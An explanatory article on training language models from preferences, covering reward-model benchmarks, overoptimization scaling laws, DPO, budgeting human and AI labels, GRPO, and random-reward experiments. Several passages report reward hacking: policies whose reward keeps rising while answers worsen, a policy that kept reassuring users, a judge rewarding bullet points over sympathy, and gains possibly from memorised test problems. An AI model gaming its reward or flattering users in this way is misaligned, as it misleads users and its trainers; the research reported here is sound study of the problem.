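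Public benchmarks use cleaner labels. RewardBench 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. In most of its six categories, the reward model has to give one correct answer a higher score than three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The categories include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, and following exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

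A category called Ties covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with only small differences between the correct ones. Large differences would teach the policy to always name the same colour.

The highest average in the paper was 84.1%, for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but that model scored only 66.3% on following exact instructions. General-purpose models from 2025 scored lower as judges, with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.

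A more practical test is best-of-N selection. A language model generates N answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers check how good the top-scoring answers are. This shows whether the reward model can identify good answers among those the policy writes, without training the policy. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, using 16 answers per prompt on tasks covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. Their best-of-N results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores.

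### Why a good score may not lead to a good policy

The benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with the reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality.

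Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These had started from a different language model than the policy, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model. Results also dropped when the reward model's comparisons used different prompts from the PPO stage. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a top reward model rather than downloading the model. This limits how far a team can avoid buying comparisons by using somebody else's reward model, because following the recipe requires a preference dataset.

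Earlier benchmarks had similar problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. The Skywork team also found that gains on RewardBench often didn't carry over to other benchmarks. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it measures how well a model classifies preferences, which is itself only a proxy for how good the trained policy will be.

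A reward model can also make the right choice for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
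| Policy after training | Improved | Collapsed |

The reward kept rising in both runs. In one example of a judge choosing the right reply for an unsound reason, a user describes a presentation that went badly, and the judge favours a sympathetic reply over a clinical one only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. The mistake does no harm on that pair, but over thousands of training steps the policy can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

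Two judges are too few to show that unsound reasons caused the collapse, and another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, classified the reasons as sound or unsound. But Lai and colleagues also trained judges to get both the verdict and the reason right. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, the share of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 fell from 46.9% with training on verdicts alone to 29.2% with training on both. The judge's accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, but policies trained with the new judges improved across several kinds of task.

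Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some matter much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for a simplified policy with a single prompt. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because training rarely encounters it. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help if the policy already writes it often, because an accurate score could keep the policy writing it for a long time before training finds something better.

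The damage from an error therefore depends on the starting policy, which may partly explain why the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The only reliable test is to train a policy with the reward model and have people or a trusted judge compare its answers with the starting policy's.

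### Overoptimization

Even a good reward model gives some answers higher scores than they deserve. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, including the overrated ones. After enough training, the policy's reward continues to rise while its answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. The Constitutional AI policy that kept reassuring users was an example.

Random error explains part of the effect. If an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally from answer to answer, then an answer that scores 4 points above average will be, on average, only 2 points better. Choosing high-scoring answers still improves quality in this case, but by less than the scores increase. Gao and colleagues observed quality falling, and concluded that simple random error couldn't explain it. One likely cause is that training moves the policy towards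 answers unlike any in the comparisons.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, because their experiment needed a very large number of labels. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

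The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves followed

best-of-N: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

where α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly overoptimization sets in. Here β is a fitted number, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α / 2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2 and be back to its starting level at d = 4. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

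"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though no simple formula fit the effect. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and didn't improve the best gold score for a given distance from the starting policy, although the paper notes that this could depend on the training settings.

A follow-up in September 2026 supplied the missing formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly as

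√( min{ log M, K } ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning treats training as a selection problem. The best of m random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. However good the algorithm is, it can't pick better than that. The formula also shows how far the policy can safely move. K should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

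To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted that model almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted the larger ones significantly worse than the formula did. The pattern held when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

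Under the formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 10% less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. At $2.80 per comparison, the smaller expansion costs about $76,000 and the larger one about $760,000.

These results come from choosing or reweighting a fixed policy's answers, not from training a policy, and none of the preferences came from people. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, and part of the improvement probably came from the wider range of prompts. A dataset with one comparison per prompt might follow a different curve. The formula also doesn't cover collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which targets the overrated answers directly and may be a better use of money than enlarging the original dataset.

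### Direct preference optimization

DPO, which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It starts from the training objective in the first section, reward minus the KL penalty. The policy that maximises this objective, which a later section examines, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where β is again the strength of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Chowdhury and colleagues set out the steps that follow.

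Solving that expression for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that does the rescaling. It would be impractical to compute, because it adds up over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so it cancels out. Substituting this reward into the earlier loss leaves

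loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] ).

The two language models can calculate every probability in this formula. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer 20 times as likely as it was and the rejected answer half as likely, the difference inside σ is about 0.37. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is then 0.59, and the loss is 0.53.

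DPO takes less computing and much less engineering than full reinforcement learning, because it doesn't train a second model and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. The results can be close. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, DPO raised the starting policy's average score on a set of standard tests from 54.1 to 60.3. Most of the PPO runs with suitable reward models reached about the same level, and the best did slightly better.

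DPO removes the reward model but still needs comparisons, because its loss requires a chosen answer and a rejected answer for every prompt. The 50,000 pairs in the general-labeling budget would cost about $140,000 with either method. A reward model trained on those pairs can also score new answers to prompts that nobody has labeled, such as the 31,000 customer prompts in InstructGPT's last stage, whereas basic DPO learns only from the pairs themselves.

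DPO is also vulnerable to bad labels and overoptimization. Chowdhury and colleagues found that its performance dropped significantly when they reversed many of the labels. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that quality rises and then falls with direct methods, just as it does when training with a reward model. DPO's comparisons also become outdated as the policy changes, which is one reason to use only the latest batches, as Meta did for Llama 3.

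## Choosing between human and AI labels on a fixed budget

In the general budget, one human comparison costs $2.80, the price of about 275 AI comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, which shows how good each kind is but not how to divide a budget between them. Two later studies are more useful for that decision, though at first they seem to disagree. One found that AI data was at least as good as human data whenever the same amount was spent on each. The other found that AI labeling added almost nothing until people corrected it.

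### Matching the dollars

Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on either human or AI-made data. The two tasks were writing helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts. They gave each data source the same budgets, from $100 to $1,000, and priced human pairs at $1.30 each. They also tested a $13,000 budget for human data to see whether far more money would let it catch up.

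| Budget | Human pairs | AI helpfulness pairs | AI summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Each model went through SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred answers in existing human datasets. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

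AI data did at least as well as every human source at every matched budget. Most of its benefit came within a few hundred dollars on helpfulness and within the first $100 on summarisation, and then the gains stopped. Sometimes more data hurt. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest counting such answers during training as an easy warning sign, though a steady count doesn't prove that the model isn't getting worse.

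The best human source for helpfulness was Nvidia's HelpSteer3. Models trained on up to $1,000 of it stayed close to the untrained baseline. With 10,000 pairs, Llama and Qwen outperformed their best versions trained on AI data, but Olmo did not. The team tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so the human data may have matched the AI data at well under $13,000.

On summarisation, human data never caught up. Qwen's win rate started at 41% and fell to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. It took about 6,000 comparisons to return to 41%, and 12,000 raised it only to 53%. Banerjee and colleagues think a small dataset can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The other two models started with almost no summarisation skill to damage.

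Mixing human and AI data didn't help either. AI pairs for helpfulness are about 130 times cheaper, so a developer who spends 90% of the money on human data still gets 14 AI pairs for every human one. The team therefore tested splits of a $13,000 budget with 95% to 99% going to human data. In nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and in several cases it did worse than both. Llama's win rate on summaries was 72% with AI data, 59% with human data and between 52% and 56% with the mixtures. The summaries from models trained on mixed data were also oddly short, averaging 37 tokens compared with 92 for AI data and 213 for human data. The result is a good reason not to simply pool the two datasets, but it is little evidence about other ways of combining people and AI.

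### How much depends on the design

The $1.30 price is the easiest assumption to question, since it came from red-teaming dialogues, but it hardly matters for summarisation. A few hundred dollars buys 10,000 to 20,000 AI-labelled pairs, and Qwen scored higher when trained on these than on 12,000 human-labelled pairs. Because the datasets were similar in size, the human labels would probably have done worse even if they had been free.

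The price of human labels matters a great deal for helpfulness. At the prices estimated earlier, 10,000 pairs could cost from about $3,300 for quick crowdwork to $125,000 in wages for three careful labels per pair. So the number of human pairs that was enough for two of the models is better evidence than the $13,000 figure.

A more serious problem is that the experiment compares whole datasets, which differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. A version of Llama 3.1 that had already been through SFT for the Tülu 3 project wrote the answers in the AI data, so a base model that imitates them learns from a trained assistant, regardless of who labeled the pairs. When Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels on identical summarisation and helpfulness pairs, the two worked about equally well. The AI data's early lead in this experiment probably comes more from its quantity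 and its answers than from better labels.

The smallest budgets for human labels also allowed very little training. Two passes over 76 pairs in batches of 16 update the model about ten times in each stage, compared with more than 1,200 times for the AI data at the same price. Ten updates can't do much to turn a base model into an assistant. Most teams would start from a public model that is already an assistant, so their first few hundred human comparisons might be more useful.

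On helpfulness, the AI judge used in the evaluation agreed with two of the authors nearly as often as they agreed with each other. On summaries, the authors agreed on only 60% of 50 comparisons, a kappa of 0.21, so it isn't clear what a correct verdict would have been. The judge was also instructed to reject summaries that repeated themselves or were longer than the post, and only then to weigh content. Models trained on human data wrote much longer summaries on average, so part of the gap in results may reflect that they were worse at stopping.

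The level at which AI data stopped helping is the least certain result. All the AI data came from one small generator and one judge, so extra examples may have added little new information. A stronger generator could raise that level, or reach it at a different cost. The finding that a few hundred dollars of AI data improves a base model substantially seems much more reliable.

### Labels inferred from Reddit votes

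Models trained on one of the human sources, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), fell below the untrained baseline in all three model families. SHP infers its labels from Reddit scores. If a comment outscored another one on the same post despite being written later, the dataset counts it as preferred.

Banerjee and colleagues had tried to clean the data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, allowing one pair per post, and requiring the winning comment to have more than twice the other's score. They suspect the labels are at fault, because votes also depend on humor, visibility and fitting in with a community. The answers are another likely cause, because SFT on forum comments teaches a model to write like a forum user, and the test compared that model with a chatbot.

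The better results that *WorldPM* reports for forum preferences don't contradict this, because they came from reward models, which don't have to imitate the comments they score. Anthropic's comparisons, which came from the same source as the test prompts, did better than SHP but worse than HelpSteer3. Whether people made the labels is therefore a poor guide to quality unless we also know what they were asked to judge and which answers they saw.

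### People correcting AI labels at Skywork

Liu and colleagues at Skywork started with 40 million public preference pairs, more than 99% of which had prompts or answers written by language models. They wanted to find out how to make good use of these pairs with a small team of annotators.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models noted each pair's task type, how controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators checked these notes and labeled some of the pairs to form a "gold" set, while AI judges labeled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones to find its weak spots.

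Each round then searched for more pairs similar to those the reward model predicted poorly. For each pair, let p be the probability the model gave to the human choice. If p was 0.5 or less, the software retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95. AI judges labeled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples.

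The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. Two reward models checked the existing labels, one of them trained only on gold data. Where the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with a label, AI judges decided. This left 26 million pairs. Adding the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed improved the reward models further, so many of those labels were probably wrong.

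The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a small test of policy training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after SFT. Reinforcement learning raised that to 34.4 with the better of Skywork's two older reward models and to 40.9 with the new one.

To find out where the gains came from, the team ran two separate experiments on the first round.

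| What changed | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| AI judges alone filtered the new pairs | +0.1 |
| People filtered them | +2.3 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| People saw only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| They also saw the AI-written notes | +1.1 |
| They followed the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

Adding similar gold examples to the AI judges' prompts added 0.9 points. In a third test, on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement, but training on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, was enough to beat the best earlier reward model.

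The 0.4-point gain for people without tools may not be real, because the three annotator groups' pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The second experiment does support paying people to look things up. This increases the time per label in the earlier cost formula, but it may be worth accepting fewer labels in exchange.

The most successful annotators used language models, and a rule against relying on them entirely left the final decision to the person. These results therefore don't show that people outperform AI. Agreement with the gold labels shows a similar pattern.

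| Who labeled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges guided by human labels and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The gold labels came from people who had such tools, which probably makes the last row look better than it should. The AI judges in the early rounds were models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Stronger judges might gain more than 0.1 points on their own, but Liu and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test the latest ones at scale.

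### Why the two studies fit together

The results seem to conflict mostly because the studies had different starting points. Banerjee and colleagues began with untrained base models and measured policy win rate per dollar, while Skywork began with an already good reward model and measured the next one's accuracy. Skywork's 12 million uncurated pairs were mostly AI-made, and adding them was much like going from $400 to $1,000 of AI data in the other study. In both cases, cheap data had already produced most of the improvement it could.

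Banerjee and colleagues used the human pairs in their mixtures only as training examples, not to correct AI labels. Skywork also used human labels to find the reward model's mistakes, guide the AI judges and help decide which of millions of other pairs to keep. That seems a much better use of labels that cost 100 times as much as AI labels, but Skywork didn't calculate how much a dollar of human checking improves a policy, and no controlled comparison at equal cost has confirmed the advantage.

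### Sending only doubtful pairs to people

If human labels are best used for corrections, the next problem is finding the AI labels that need correcting. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested using a reward model to find them. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The software then trains a reward model on those labels and subtracts the model's score for each rejected answer from its score for the chosen one.

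A large positive difference means the label fits what the reward model has learned. A negative difference means the reward model's scores contradict the label, even though it was trained on that label, often because the AI judge mislabeled the pair. The software reverses the labels with the most negative differences and sends the pairs with the next most negative differences to people for labeling. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable. Early rounds leave out many of the uncertain pairs in between, and later rounds include more of them. The final reward model labels the whole dataset.

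Xu and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 6% of the labels from people, and on OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, with 7%. The table gives each DPO policy's win rate against the SFT model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | Anthropic data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
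| AI, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For the Anthropic data, 6% is about 9,700 of 161,000 pairs. At $2.80 each, labeling them would cost about $27,000, instead of $450,000 for the full set. The method stopped working without the human labels. It also improved very little when the researchers neither repeated those labels nor left out uncertain pairs, because the far more numerous AI labels outweighed them.

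The saving is probably overstated, however, because nobody labeled anything for the experiment. The researchers trained a reward model on existing human labels, reversed the 20% to 25% of labels that didn't match its predictions, and treated the result as the truth. Another reward model can learn these labels more easily because the simulated annotators never contradicted them and a reward model had helped produce them.

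Real annotators would do worse on the pairs that confuse an AI judge. These are often near-ties or ambiguous requests, where people disagree too, and they take longer to read. If each doubtful pair took three times as long, 6% of the labels would cost 18% of the full price. The advantage over random selection is more believable than the exact saving because both methods used the same corrected labels.

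Experts can also settle the rule behind a group of doubtful cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) does this for text annotation in general, using disagreement between models to decide which parts of a written codebook the experts should revise. Suppose several judges disagree about whether an answer to the landlord question should ask where the tenant lives before giving advice. A housing lawyer could write a rule about that once, and the judges could apply it to every similar question. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on preference data.

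### Example answers or comparisons

Developers who start from a base model must also pay for SFT, which needs example answers. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a budget between SFT and preference data. They trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 100 to 20,000 examples for four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, following exact instructions and school mathematics), varying SFT's share of each budget from none to all.

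With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on SFT worked best. Above that, the best share for comparisons grew with the budget. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT, so a better split reduced the data needed by up to a factor of four.

Skipping SFT altogether hurt results, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. DPO penalises moving away from the reference model, which in this case was very unlikely to write step-by-step answers. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO fixed the problem and improved results on the mathematics test by 15% to 20%.

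These results assume that an example answer and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a human-written answer costs one to two times as much as a comparison, but one of the two prices behind that estimate is again the $0.67 list price from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. An ideal answer that takes a professional hours to write costs far more than they estimate. Underestimating this cost doesn't undermine their advice, because when they simulated answers costing up to ten times as much as comparisons, comparisons looked even better after some initial SFT.

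The split doesn't have to be exact. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that for most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits gave at least 90% of the best performance. This share was generally greater for larger models, partly because they score higher, so a 10% margin allows a bigger drop in score.

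Wang and colleagues recommend trying five splits on the smallest model in a family, finding those within 5% or 10% of the best, and using the middle of that range for the large model. In their tests on models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, this method gave an acceptable split 94.3% of the time at the 5% tolerance and 97.1% at the 10% tolerance. These rates are less impressive when more than half of all splits are acceptable.

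Running the procedure also costs more than the budget itself. Two of the five trials each spend the whole budget on one kind of data, so a developer with $10,000 would need $10,000 of example answers and another $10,000 of comparisons. The procedure makes sense for cheap AI-made data. For human data, it is more sensible to skip the trials and put about a quarter of the budget into example answers. A team whose starting model has already been through SFT may not need to buy any example answers.

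### A procedure for three budgets

The budgets below are examples, and the boundaries between them are a matter of judgment. All of them use the general-labeling prices from earlier.

With **about $3,000**, the first step is to test the AI judge. Having two people label the same 200 pairs would cost about $750. If the judge agrees with each of them nearly as often as they agree with each other, about $500 would buy 50,000 AI-labeled pairs. Training on increasing amounts of them can stop when the policy stops improving. The remaining money would pay for about 900 human comparisons between the new policy and the old one, which are the only way to find out whether people like the result. Human training data is a poor buy at this level because all $3,000 would pay for about 1,100 pairs, fewer than the 2,000 or so that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed. If the judge fails the test, a few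 hundred good example answers for SFT are a better use of the money.

**A good plan for about $50,000** starts with AI labels for the first 100,000 pairs, at roughly $1,000, and the 780-pair human test set described earlier, at about $2,200. Around $40,000 then goes to up to 14,000 human labels for pairs where the reward model and the AI judge disagree. These are bought in at least two batches, with retraining in between. Each batch includes some random pairs, to show how often the AI labels are wrong in general and whether choosing doubtful pairs works better than choosing at random. The rest of the money pays for testing the policy.

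In Liu and colleagues' own example for this budget, half the money goes to 50,000 human-checked pairs at $0.50 each. The other half is supposed to cover 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each and several million pairs filtered at $0.01 each, but the AI labels alone would use it up. Buying 250,000 AI labels instead would leave enough to filter 1.25 million pairs. Teams that can't get human checks for $0.50 should plan for far fewer of them.

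A budget of **$500,000 or more** can support a vendor contract and repeated rounds of human labeling on the policy's latest answers. AI labels should still cover whatever the AI judge handles well. Human labelers should concentrate on subjects where it fails and on tastes specific to the product, and they should have search tools and enough time to use them. After each batch, the developer should train one policy with the new labels and one without, and have people compare the two. If they can't tell the difference, the developer should change the prompts or improve the instructions for the next batch, or not buy it.

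The choice between these plans depends more on the number of pairs than on the dollar amount. At expert prices, $500,000 buys only about 6,700 pairs, so a developer in a specialist field should follow the $50,000 plan and use experts only for the doubtful cases.

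## What happens when nothing can score the answers

All three spending plans depend on a person, program or AI judge that can tell a better answer from a worse one. Without one, the target policy for training is the model the developers started with.

### Equal rewards return the reference model

The objective in the first section was the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For each prompt x, one policy maximises it:

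π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling sum from the derivation of DPO. Putting that derivation's expression for r back into the objective gives

β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero. The best possible policy is therefore π* itself.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1.

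| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Weights if only answer 2 earns a reward of 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Best policy | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Weights if every answer earns 1 | 1.36 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| Best policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |

When every answer to a prompt gets the same reward c, the factor e^(c/β) multiplies every weight and also their sum, so it cancels. This holds for any value of c, even if c changes from prompt to prompt. Without the KL penalty, every policy gets the same average reward, so the objective doesn't rank any policy above another.

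### Zero gradient and zero advantage

Training approaches the best policy in small steps. The simplest method, the policy gradient, samples an answer and adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. The average step is

E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. If the reward is always c, the average becomes

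c · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = c · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = c · ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

The model computes the probabilities of the three answers from adjustable numbers called logits, one for each answer. If every answer earns a reward of 1, sampling answer 2 raises its logit by 0.7, and sampling either of the others lowers it by 0.3. The model samples answer 2 30% of the time, so the average change is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The changes in a single batch rarely cancel exactly, so the policy can still drift a little.

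Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced for training on mathematics, removes that wandering when rewards are equal. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of four attempts at a problem that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. If the attempts all score 0 or all score 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Verma's first run stayed at a reward of 0.000 for 156 steps because the model couldn't yet do the task. A flat reward like this is easy to mistake for stable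 training.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make GRPO train on noise as strongly as on a real difference in quality. Suppose an AI judge has no basis for choosing between four answers and gives them 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.99. The advantages are still about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

### The random-reward experiments

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after GRPO training with rewards decided by coin toss. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that solved 49.4% of the problems before training. The gains are surprising because a coin-toss reward has the same average for every answer, so it shouldn't improve a model.

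| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Only the coin-toss reward carried no information. Rewarding wrong answers still favours responses that reach a clear result, and many of the wrong labels were close to the correct answer.

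The effect depended heavily on the model. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more slowly under random rewards, while models from the Llama 3 family and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, barely improved or got worse. The effect also depended on the test. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were newer than any of the models' training data, every substitute for the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

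The experiment also included a constant reward of zero, which left the model unchanged, as expected mathematically. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward, the score eventually rose. At that rate, most groups have equal rewards and provide no training signal, but a single rewarded answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9.

### Why coin tosses could help

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual tendency to write Python code in its answers could explain part of the gain. Before this training, 65% of its answers contained code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

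Prompting alone produced much of the improvement. Shao and colleagues made Qwen begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 21.6 points. The team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt with irrelevant filler text added 19.4 points to Qwen's score, nearly as much as training with coin-toss rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least exceed the gain from methods that need no training, such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

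Shao and colleagues attribute the way random rewards favour code to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that typically stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than 20% of its previous value. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this strengthens habits the model already has. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper. In the 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation and add that such gains don't reflect real improvements in capability.

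Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion about clipping. In repeated runs on the same Qwen model, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. A stronger model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, also improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the unclipped run became unstable.

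They argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. If a model gets 12 answers right in a group of 16, accurate rewards would put the correct answers a combined 3 points above the group average. For a weaker model with 8 correct answers, the figure would be 4. Random rewards reduce both figures to zero on average, so the stronger model loses 3 points and the weaker one loses 4, but neither is still pushed toward correct answers. The smaller loss may explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

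A simpler possibility is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, whereas Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore introduced newly generated arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised shortcuts. Chen and colleagues' Llama result is weak evidence against this explanation, because the models behind that version of Llama also showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

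Memorised tests probably aren't the whole explanation, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one after 5 billion more tokens of selected text. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers and coin-toss rewards, 16 times for each combination.

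| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
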